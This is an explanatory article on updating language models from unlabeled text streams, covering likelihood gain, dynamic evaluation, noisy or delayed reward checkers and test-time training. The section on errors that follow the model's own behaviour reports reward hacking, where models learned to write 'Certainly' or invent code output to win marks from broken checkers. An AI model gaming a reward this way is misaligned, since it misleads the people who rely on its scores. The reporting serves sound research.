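# Learning from Unlabeled Data Streams: Intrinsic Rewards When Downstream Performance Is Unavailable, Noisy or Delayed

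## What a model can learn from text that nobody has marked

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and training normally ends before anyone uses the model. New text keeps arriving, however. Learning from an unlabeled data stream means updating the model on this later text without any accompanying questions, grades or corrections.

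Suppose a model is updated every morning on a new batch of a factory's maintenance reports. In three months an engineer will ask which pumps failed and what the repair crew replaced, but until then there are no questions to score, and so no way to measure whether each update helped. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) test a version of this case in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. They cut a long document into segments of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), update the model on one segment after another, and ask their question only at the end, without showing the document again. They write that in such settings downstream performance, which is how well the model does the job people want from it (here, answering the engineer), is "unavailable, noisy, or delayed". Each piece of text the model receives is called a context, and a stream is a sequence of contexts that may not be available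 again.

The engineer could paste the old reports into the prompt or have software search for the right ones. Wang and colleagues point out that models can make poor use of evidence far back in a long prompt, and that the usefulness of search depends on which documents it returns. Their alternative is to write the content into the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. Someone then has to tell good updates from bad ones using little more than the text and those probabilities.

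### Scoring a sentence

At every position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to give each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear. This product becomes tiny within a few words, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is called the log-likelihood of the passage, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. A log-likelihood closer to zero means better prediction.

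Suppose a report contains the sentence "Pump seven failed again", and each word is one token. The probabilities below, from before and after an update on the report, are invented.

| Token | Probability before | Logarithm | Probability after | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| seven | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| failed | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| again | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
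| Whole sentence | 0.00001 | −11.51 | 0.00016 | −8.74 |

The sentence has become 16 times as probable, so its log-likelihood has risen by 2.77 nats, which is the likelihood gain of the update. Half of the gain comes from the word "seven", which is what the engineer will want to know. But the gain doesn't depend on whether the information is useful, and it would be just as large if the model had learned the standard heading at the top of every report.

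To compare passages of different lengths, people usually quote perplexity, which Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. In the example it falls from 17.8 to 8.9. A perplexity of 17.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were picking evenly among 18 tokens each time. Perplexity depends on how the software splits text into tokens and how much earlier text the model uses for each prediction. Hugging Face measured the same model, GPT-2 large, on the benchmark WikiText-2 and got 19.44 with separate windows of 1,024 tokens, but 16.44 with overlapping windows, which gave the model more earlier text for its predictions. A comparison of a model before and after an update therefore has to use the same tokenization and windows, or an apparent improvement may come from the measurement rather than the update.

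### Changing the weights

Training needs a loss, a number to minimize. For language models, this is usually the average negative log-likelihood of the text. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. A gradient step changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A few such steps on this morning's reports make the model assign their wording a higher probability. No one has to label the reports, because the next word serves as the correct answer. When a model updates its weights this way on the input it meets in use, researchers call it test-time training.

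Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the common shortcut, an adapter that leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins. After training, its owner can add BA permanently to the weights or subtract it again, which makes it easy to try an update and reject it if necessary.

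Adapters have limited capacity. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets but learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. An endless stream would presumably fill any single adapter. Wang and colleagues merge each adapter into the model before moving on to the next segment.

A gradient can only improve something that varies smoothly with the weights, and many decisions don't. For example, when choosing which of a model's 28 layers should receive an adapter, there is no slope to follow from one list of layers to another. The usual remedy is a reward, which is a score given to a choice after it has been tried. The model proposes several choices, the training program tries each and scores the result, and further training makes the better choices more likely. A model that learns to choose outputs that earn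 reward is called a policy.

Thinking Machines estimate that a loss on text supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a reward in the usual policy-gradient methods (which raise the probability of well-rewarded outputs) supplies on the order of one bit per attempt. One of their runs made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so its rewards supplied about 320,000 bits in total. On this estimate, a reward is a poor way to teach a model the contents of a report but a reasonable way to teach it a decision. The design of Wang and colleagues fits this well. It uses the loss to train the passage into the adapter, and uses a reward built from the same log-likelihoods only to decide where the adapters go.

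### Rewards from the text and rewards from the answers

An intrinsic reward is a training score computed from the model's own probabilities or outputs, without labels or an outside judge. Two quite different kinds of score fit this definition.

A text-based reward measures how well the model predicts text it was given. Likelihood gain is the simplest example. Because the model did not write the report, comparing its predictions with the report can provide new information. If the model gave "seven" a probability of 0.05 and the report contains "seven", the comparison provides a fact about the factory that the model did not have.

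An answer-based reward measures how confident the model is in its own answers, or how often those answers agree. Suppose the model answers "Which pump failed on Monday?" ten times, and six of the answers name pump four. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each of those six and 0 to the others. If the report names pump seven, the reward is wrong, and nothing in its calculation can reveal the error. Putting the report in the prompt might well improve the answers, but the reward still does not check them against it.

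A model that usually answers a question correctly but sometimes slips gains from training that favours its usual answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that what the model already knows limits these gains, and found that accuracy eventually collapses if such training goes on for long. In their view, text-based rewards avoid this limit because the supply of fresh text is practically unbounded. This is a persuasive account of where new information can come from, but it does not establish whether a model that predicts the text better can also use what the text contains.

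Researchers disagree about which rewards to call "intrinsic". He et al. reserve the term for rewards based on confidence and agreement, and class rewards from unlabeled text as external because the text is a standard independent of the model. Wang et al. call likelihood gain intrinsic because it needs no questions or labels. Both usages are defensible, because a text-based reward takes its target from outside the model but its measurement from inside. From here on, "intrinsic" covers both kinds of reward, and "text-based" and "answer-based" distinguish them.

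### Older versions of the idea

Training on a stream of text goes back at least to 2010, when Mikolov and colleagues proposed dynamic evaluation for neural language models. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017) improved the method in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*. Their model predicts a short segment of the test text, five words long in the word-level experiments. They score the prediction before taking one gradient step on that segment, so the score never includes words the model has already trained on. Each step also pulls the weights slightly back towards their original values, which lets old adaptations fade. Perplexity fell from 66.1 to 44.3 on WikiText-2 and from 57.7 to 51.1 on the Penn Treebank, which is newspaper text. Krause and colleagues think the method benefits from the order of WikiText-2, which keeps related articles in sequence. A feed of daily reports would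 have some of the same continuity. According to Clark, Guu and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Fast Weight Language Models*, dynamic evaluation takes more than three times the computation of ordinary use.

Answer-based training grew out of earlier work in image classification. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p log p over the possible classes, is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. In the mid-2000s, Grandvalet and Bengio used low entropy as a training goal for unlabeled examples. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same goal after deployment, using only the incoming test images. Training on a single image would be useless, because the classifier could put all its probability on its first guess. *Tent* therefore adjusts less than 1% of the weights and shares them across a batch of images. On ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially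 corrupted photographs, its error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a method that only re-estimated the statistics of the images.

*Tent* also includes an early failure. A classifier that had learned digits from photographs of house numbers adapted well to handwritten digits, and its error fell from 18.2% to 8.2%. In the opposite direction, from handwriting to house numbers, error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because greater confidence does little good when most of the first guesses are wrong. Later work moved from one new set of images to streams that keep changing. The survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, names two recurring dangers in that setting: the classifier loses what it knew before deployment, and early mistakes feed into later updates.

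Both of these methods minimise a loss. Using prediction as a *reward* comes from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by acting and collecting rewards. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recounts that his first version, in 1990, rewarded the agent for prediction errors, on the theory that a large error leaves much to learn. An agent with that reward will keep watching a screen of white noise, because it can never predict it. His 1991 version rewarded improvement in prediction instead. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to prediction error because they knew of no practical way to measure improvement. They tried to filter out anything that the agent could not influence and that could not affect it. Their agent got through a good part of the first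 level of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and found that it often led them to do what the designers' scores rewarded, though randomness in the environment still caused problems.

The 1991 idea is close to likelihood gain. Schmidhuber insists that the old predictor and the new one be scored on the same data, and the reward is the number of bits saved. This protects against noise less well in text than on the screen of white noise, which never shows the same picture twice. A stored report stays the same, so a model can memorise a random serial number in it and be rewarded for it.

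### The assumption behind every intrinsic reward

The engineer wants answers, but an intrinsic reward measures something else. Schmidhuber openly assumed that a better account of past data can only help with later prediction and with tasks set from outside, and he deliberately set aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. Dynamic evaluation hardly needed this assumption, because its users wanted lower perplexity and measured it directly. The assumption becomes necessary when a model trains on reports and then has to answer questions about them.

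Wang and colleagues found that training on unmarked text improved a model's answers in one experiment but not in another. In the unsuccessful one, they trained an adapter on 100 short passages together, along with statements that followed from them, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. The model then answered 26.52% of the questions about the passages correctly, compared with 28.17% without any training or access to the passages. The drop is small and may be partly chance, but training on all the material should have raised the score a good deal. They attribute the result to a mismatch of form, since the training text consisted of statements and the test consisted of questions. In the other experiment, the same kind of training on whole documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised accuracy from 29.5% to 41.5%, though with only 20 documents. Both experiments used the same type of loss,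 and the researchers needed questions with known answers to find out where the training had worked. The model in the factory will not have such questions for three months.

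## Deciding whether to use a noisy score, wait for a late one, or do without

The engineer's questions give the factory a late score. A program that quizzed the model every morning and sometimes marked it wrongly would give a noisy one, and if nobody ever checked the model's answers there would be no score at all. Wang and colleagues mention the three conditions together, but the remedies differ. Asking more questions helps against noise, for example, and does nothing about a score that has not arrived. A reasonable way to decide is:

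1. If a score arrives before someone must accept or reject an update, estimate how often it is wrong. Use it if it still favours better updates, and ask enough questions to see past the errors.
2. If the errors depend on how the model writes its answers, more questions will not help. Repair the checker, or mix in marks from a source you trust.
3. If the only good score comes later, predict it from what you can measure now, and test the prediction when the score arrives.
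4. If no score will ever come, choose an intrinsic reward that worked on similar material with known answers, and consider leaving the model alone.

### Noisy scores

Suppose a program writes questions from the morning's reports and marks each answer right or wrong. (SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material, uses task scores of this general kind.) The program accepts a fraction *a* of the wrong answers, which are false positives, and rejects a fraction *b* of the right ones, which are false negatives. If the model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, its average mark is

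(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

As long as a + b is below 1, the average mark rises with p, so the better of two updates still gets the higher average. At exactly 1 the marks carry no information, and above 1 the worse update gets the higher average.

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a = 0.1 of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b = 0.2 of correct ones. If one update gives 50% correct answers and another gives 60%, their average marks are 0.45 and 0.52, so the checker shrinks a true difference of 0.10 to 0.07. With n questions per update, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n, where p₁ and p₂ are the average marks. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, a perfect checker needs 4 × 0.49/0.10² = 196 questions per update, and the noisy one needs 4 × 0.497/0.07², or about 406. The number of questions needed grows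 roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)², so with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 it would be about 2,200.

Estimating a and b requires answers whose correctness is known. In this example, fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones would be enough to estimate their sum to within about 0.14 and show that it is below 1.

If both rates are known, replacing each mark with (mark − a)/(1 − a − b) also removes the distortion on average. This doesn't change which update ranks higher if both face the same error rates, and it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, but it can matter in training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used these same rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found that corrected training came close to training on perfect marks. They also tested a real checker for mathematics answers, which tends to reject correct answers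 in unexpected formats. To estimate b, they had a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejections. A correction that needs only b then added 1.4 to 2.4 points to average accuracy across four models.

### Training on noisy marks

Choosing between two finished updates is easier than training on the marks, because training repeats the checker's errors thousands of times. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether noise merely slows learning or changes where it ends up. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, and randomly flipped the results of the tests that checked them. Before training it solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps the results were:

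| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | 1 − a − b | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The threshold matches the formula. Rad and colleagues also predict that any checker with a + b below 1 leads to the same final accuracy, but their runs were too short to show this. The prediction does not hold if training includes the common penalty for drifting away from the original model, because noise then also lowers the final accuracy.

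False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same value of 1 − a − b, probably because the model's starting accuracy was low. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a mark of 1 was rare but always meant a correct program. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, nearly three-quarters of the programs got a 1, and only about one in six of those was correct. By the same arithmetic, a checker that never rejects a correct answer would be better for a model that is almost always right.

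Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in a model with 8 billion parameters. In their main experiment, each error reversed the marks of every attempt at a problem. With up to 20% of problems reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of clean training, although at 20% the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing all of a problem's marks also reverses its update, so the average update shrinks but keeps its direction. Errors in single attempts or single tests did more harm, and a rate of 10% lowered the score by about 4 points, with two runs for each type of error. When another language model replaced the tests, the result depended on the judge. Peak scores were 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.900 for the real tests.

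### Errors that follow the model's own behaviour

The calculation assumes that both updates face the same a and b. Suppose update A gives 60% correct answers and update B gives 50%, but B has also made the model write in a confident style, which leads the checker to accept 40% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. B's average mark is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, while A's is still 0.52. The worse update scores higher even though a + b for B is 0.6, well below 1. Asking more questions would only increase confidence in the wrong choice.

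Training can produce this situation by itself, since a model that earns reward for a style will use it more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker but stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" version, because the model opened with the word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and had little left to gain by improving. Accuracy fell to 0.6% with the "python" version, because the model learned to write code and then make up its output.

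The outcome depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rare triggers that went with bad answers mostly disappeared. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

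A related experiment comes closer to intrinsic rewards because its wrong answers came from the model itself. Earlier work had suggested that models can learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined one of those keys, made up of a model's own wrong answers, and found that about 16% of the entries were actually correct. When they removed these and trained the same model on the rest, it scored 9 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than with clean training, and no higher than when it was rewarded simply for putting its answer in a box. Corrections of the kind Cai and colleagues propose didn't help when half the key was wrong. Zhu and Kang blame a loop in which the model collects reward for mistakes it was already inclined to make.

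Not every systematic error leads to this. Programming tests often let some wrong programs through, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) places such tests well on the safe side of the threshold, because on average they still distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. They also warn that a checker's error rates can change. In one case, a checker without access to the right answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. That raises a from 0.32 to 0.83, so if b were 0.2, a + b would exceed 1.

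A reward based on the model's own confidence or agreement is especially risky, because the same weights produce both the answers and the reward's errors. An independent checker with a known error rate of 30% may therefore be a better guide than a precise measurement of the model's confidence. Occasional scores from a trusted source can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker at every tenth step, the runs that had stalled recovered most of their lost accuracy. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate and needed the perfect checker at every second step.

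### Late scores

Firms that test changes to a website have the same problem as the factory. They want to know whether a change will keep customers for a year, but they have to decide within weeks. They usually use the surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues formalised. It predicts the late outcome from several early measurements, using past cases in which both are known. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), it is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], where Y is the late outcome, S the early measurements and X whatever was known beforehand. To judge a new change, the firm averages μ over the customers who received it.

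For the factory, Y would be the percentage of the engineer's questions that the model answers correctly after three months. The early measurements could be the likelihood gain on new reports, G, and the fall in log-likelihood on older ones, L, both in nats per sentence. Suppose data from past quarters gave the rule Y = 30 + 5G − 4L (the coefficients are invented). The predicted score is 41% for an update with G = 3 and L = 1, and 38% for one with G = 4 and L = 3. Someone choosing between them by this index would therefore reject the update with the larger likelihood gain.

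The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that once you know the early measurements, knowing which update produced them doesn't help you predict the late score. Surrogacy fails if one kind of update raises G by teaching the model what the repair crew did, and another raises it just as much by teaching serial numbers. Adding measurements can help, such as separate scores for part names and standard headings. Another assumption is comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes as early and late measurements having the same relationship in the old and new data. If the engineer starts asking about costs instead of pumps, the old rule no longer applies. Training a model to raise the index could presumably break the relationship too, since the past updates weren't selected for a high index.

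Hidden common causes can also mislead. In a quiet month the reports may be short and plain, which makes them easy to learn and the later questions easy to answer. High gains will then coincide with high scores in the record even if the gains contributed nothing. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a more extreme case, in which a change to a subscription service greatly increases use among people who were never going to cancel and slightly reduces it among people who were close to cancelling, so average use rises while the number of subscribers falls.

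The method has worked reasonably well on customers. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months, but choosing whom to target by raw revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of tests at Netflix, concluded that the index caught enough of the useful changes to make many short tests a better choice than fewer long ones. It is not known whether the index would work as well for updates to a language model. Likelihood gain alone is what *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls a proxy metric, a single short-run measurement that may be informative about long-run effects. Raw early revenue is the same kind of metric, and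 its poor results in the 2020 study are a reason for caution.

When the engineer's questions arrive, the factory can use them to test the rule. If the predictions rank the updates correctly but at the wrong level, refitting the coefficients is enough. If the ranking is wrong, the early measurements are missing something that new coefficients can't supply. For either check, the factory would have to run at least two copies of the model under different update rules and record G and L each day, because one score after ninety merged updates doesn't show which of them helped. Two copies over four quarters give only eight late scores, enough to fit one or two coefficients. One check per ninety updates is also much rarer than the one in ten that failed to save the "python" run, so a late score may come too late for this quarter's model, though it can improve the next quarter's rule.

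### No score at all

Without any outside score, anyone who uses likelihood gain must assume that better prediction brings better answers. Rewarding agreement assumes that the model's most common answer is usually right, because such training tends to settle on whichever answer led at the start, as Hwang and Hwang (2026) show in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. Researchers even disagree about the sign of some rewards. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) describe one group that rewards models for becoming more certain and another that rewards them for staying uncertain enough to explore. The unlabeled stream can't be used to settle this dispute, so the best available evidence is a trial on similar material for which someone has the answers.

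Many deployed models have users who react to what they do, though. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested whether small models can learn from those reactions. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online store, for a simulated user who commented on each result. Every night the model trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted and on recent lessons from earlier nights. Regular exams on 50 separate tasks measured its progress on a scale from 0 to 100. The study included 127 runs across WebShop and a second benchmark, lasting from days to a year.

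The model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there when its attempts were judged by the true outcome. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. The score still fell when the model could also read the user's comments. In year-long runs, self-judging models peaked at 52 and ended at 5, so leaving them untrained would have been better. Scores also declined with all four adapter designs. Only the self-judging models got second attempts and an extra form of training, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

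Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. When users reacted as people do, an early version of this model counted politeness as approval. One shopper, for whom the model being trained had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, so the failed attempt became a lesson. In three of five runs, one to three lessons like this caused a collapse after the first night.

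A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook polite complaints and give-ups for success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more real approvals. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs that used the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day instead of twenty. Having so few may have caused the decline, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

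Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first two weeks tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs. Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. However, the models mostly gained or lost a simple skill, the habit of completing a purchase, and a subtler skill might not disappear so quickly.

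The second benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service, and its customers cannot see the database that records whether the agent did what they asked. They often thanked it sincerely after a failure, and 80% of the lessons were failed tasks. Before any training, the judge found approval after 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. In the noise formula, that makes a = 0.30 and b = 0.94. Their sum is 1.24, which is above 1, so the reactions favoured failure. The figures for all domains together rest on only 34 approvals, but the training results are consistent with them. After 30 days of learning from reactions, models with 1.7 billion parameters solved 2% of the airline tasks, down from 25%.

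In this setting, models of that size got worse overall even when they learned only from successes confirmed by the true outcome, dropping from 23% to 13% across all the test tasks. They improved on airline tasks, which supplied about three-quarters of their training examples, but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which they never trained on.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things out of politeness. In the factory, a second repair order for the same pump could be used in the same way. It would be late and somewhat noisy, but it would depend on the pump rather than on the model's own answers.

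## Scoring an update by how much better it predicts the text

A second repair order may take weeks to arrive, but the factory can compute the likelihood gain within seconds of an update. For a context c it is

log p_new(c) − log p_old(c),

where p_old(c) is the probability the model gave the context before the update and p_new(c) is the probability it gives afterwards.

Suppose a report has 2,048 tokens and an update lowers the average loss on it from 2.50 to 2.35 nats per token. Perplexity falls from e^2.50 = 12.18 to e^2.35 = 10.49. The gain is 2,048 × 0.15, or about 307 nats. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts this to 443 bits.

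These are ordinary computer storage bits. If a sender and a receiver have the same language model, a standard compression method can encode a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The report takes about 7,387 bits with the old model and 6,943 with the new one, so the update saves 443 bits, or 55 bytes. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) takes the term "recoding probability" for p_new from this link to compression, and calls the difference in logarithms the prediction gain.

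Their analysis also explains why the gain from repeated material fades. If a model behaves as though it had seen something N times before, seeing it once more yields a gain of about log(1 + 1/N), which is 0.69 nats for N = 1, 0.11 for N = 9 and 0.01 for N = 99. A standard heading therefore soon yields little reward, but a serial number that is new each day keeps yielding some.

The gain can be left as a total or divided by the number of tokens. The choice makes no difference when comparing two updates on the same report, but it matters when adding up gains from different texts. A 50-token alarm message that improves by one nat per token contributes 50 nats to the total, while the long report contributes 307 from a much smaller improvement per token. Long documents therefore dominate the total unless each gain is divided by length, which makes a short message count as heavily as a long one.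 Falls in perplexity are harder to compare, because a reduction of 0.15 nats per token always lowers perplexity by 14%, which is 1.7 points from 12.18 but 14 points from 100.

### The report just learned, or the next one

A more important choice is which text to score. If it is the report the model has just trained on, an update can earn a large reward because the model has memorised that report. The table gives invented losses for two updates made on Monday's report. Both reports have 2,048 tokens.

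| | Loss on Monday's report | Gain | Loss on Tuesday's report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2.50 | | 2.50 | |
| Update A | 1.20 | 2,662 nats | 2.53 | −61 nats |
| Update B | 2.35 | 307 nats | 2.40 | 205 nats |

A has mostly memorised the wording of Monday's report. Its score on that report is almost nine times B's, but it predicts Tuesday's report slightly worse than the original model does, while B has learned something that carries over to Tuesday's report.

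In compression terms, the likelihood gain leaves out the bits needed to send the new weights, without which the receiver can't decode the shorter message. Even a rank-8 adapter for one matrix has 65,536 numbers, which take about a million bits at the usual precision. An adapter could store the whole report and reduce the report's code to almost nothing, and the likelihood gain would be large even though the information had only moved into the weights. If the update is instead scored on Tuesday's report, before any training on it, no weights need to be sent, because the receiver has already decoded Monday's report and can repeat the same update.

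*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) uses gains like these to decide what a network should practise next, and makes the same distinction. It describes the gain on the sample just used for training as a biased estimate of progress on the task, and proposes measuring the gain on a second sample from the same task. Even so, the biased estimate generally led to the best performance in the 2017 experiments, according to *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* (2019). This may be because one small step on one sample leaves little room for memorising. The bias should be worse when a model goes over the same report many times, which it must do to remember the details.

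The next report is also an imperfect test. Tuesday's report will probably use the same part names and abbreviations as Monday's, so an update that teaches these will score well. But if Tuesday's report doesn't mention pump seven, an update gets no credit for storing "the crew replaced the seal on pump seven", even though this is what the engineer will ask about in three months. The score on Monday's report can reflect that the model learned the sentence, but it can't be used to distinguish a memorised fact from memorised noise.

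Whichever text the factory uses, it has to score both the old and the new model on that same text, as Schmidhuber insisted. Otherwise, an easier report on Tuesday would look like progress. With an adapter, the factory doesn't need to store a second full model, because the old model is the new one with the adapter switched off.

### Dynamic evaluation, step by step

Dynamic evaluation applies the second kind of scoring to a whole stream. In the form that Krause and colleagues gave it in 2017, the procedure is:

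1. Keep a copy θ₀ of the trained weights, and start with the current weights θ equal to it.
2. Compute the log-likelihood of the next segment with θ and record it.
3. Compute the gradient ∇L of the loss on that segment, and replace θ with θ − η∇L + λ(θ₀ − θ).
4. Go to the next segment and repeat from step 2.

Here η is the learning rate, and λ sets how quickly the weights return to their original values. With λ = 0.01, an adaptation loses half its size after about 69 segments. The likelihood gain over the whole stream is the sum of the recorded log-likelihoods minus the same sum for a model that never changes.

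The early results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much each part of the method helped. Krause and colleagues started with a plain LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers, which had a perplexity of 85.6 on the Penn Treebank with fixed weights. Updating after every word, as in the 2010 version, lowered it to 76.2. Updating every five words gave 75.6, and adding the pull towards the original weights gave 74.8. Scaling each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient lowered perplexity to 72.2, and scaling the pull in a similar way lowered it to 71.7. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from simply updating after every word.

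They also took a model trained on Wikipedia text containing very little Spanish and gave it a stream of Spanish parliamentary speeches. Its advantage over the fixed model kept growing as it read. When it read more Wikipedia text instead, the advantage stopped growing after 2,000 to 3,000 characters. This makes sense if dynamic evaluation mostly helps a model adapt to an unfamiliar kind of text.

Transformers left less room for improvement because they can already use a long stretch of earlier text. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) still reduced the perplexity of Transformer-XL on the Wikipedia benchmark WikiText-103 from 18.1 to 16.4. This time the best value of λ was zero. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used a stream of dated documents, which is closer to the factory's situation, and took several gradient steps on each document. It tuned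 the learning rate on three months of documents and tested on two years.

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein et al., 2024) tested models on 100 old books in a row, 11.8 million tokens in all. The models had already trained on other books of the same kind. In a typical run, the loss was 2.26 nats per token with fixed weights and 2.23 with continuous updating. Restoring the original weights at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20. Continuous updating reduced the total loss by 350,000 nats, and updating with resets reduced it by 530,000. Just after the start of a new book, the continuously updated model often did worse than the fixed one because it had specialised in the earlier books.

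The procedure that scored best on prediction discarded everything it had learned from the previous book. A factory that chose its update rule by this score alone might erase what the model had learned whenever the reports changed subject, which would be a serious problem for the engineer. The score on the next text has to be combined with a penalty for forgetting earlier texts.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that updating helped more when the books were unfamiliar, though some benefit remained even after training on 10,000 similar books. They expect weights to be better for storing style or topic, and the prompt to be better for details. If they are right, much of a likelihood gain could come from things the engineer will never ask about.

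Recent work still uses the basic loop. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) introduces its method with the same rule applied after every token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the update's target to the model's internal representation at the next position. It reports gains of 5.6 and 3.7 points for two released models on LongBench-v2, which asks questions about long documents. A falling loss would not have established that the answers improved. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) adds that a good score late in a stream can reflect adaptation to everything earlier rather than learning from the latest item. It recommends comparing a model that carries its updates forward with one that resets.

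### Training on the questions

So far the model has trained on documents. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains it on the questions people ask, without the answers. The paper's method, TLM, updates the model to lower the perplexity of the question, which is meant to improve its answer.

TLM has two further parts. It skips questions that the model already predicts well, and gives the others a weight of

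S(x) = 0.10 × P(x)/P₀ if P(x) > P₀, and 0 otherwise,

where P(x) is the perplexity of question x and P₀ is e³, or about 20. A question with perplexity 40 gets a weight of 0.2, and one with perplexity 15 gets none. TLM also trains only a rank-8 LoRA adapter. When Hu and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the model lost more of its ability to solve the school mathematics problems in the benchmark GSM8K.

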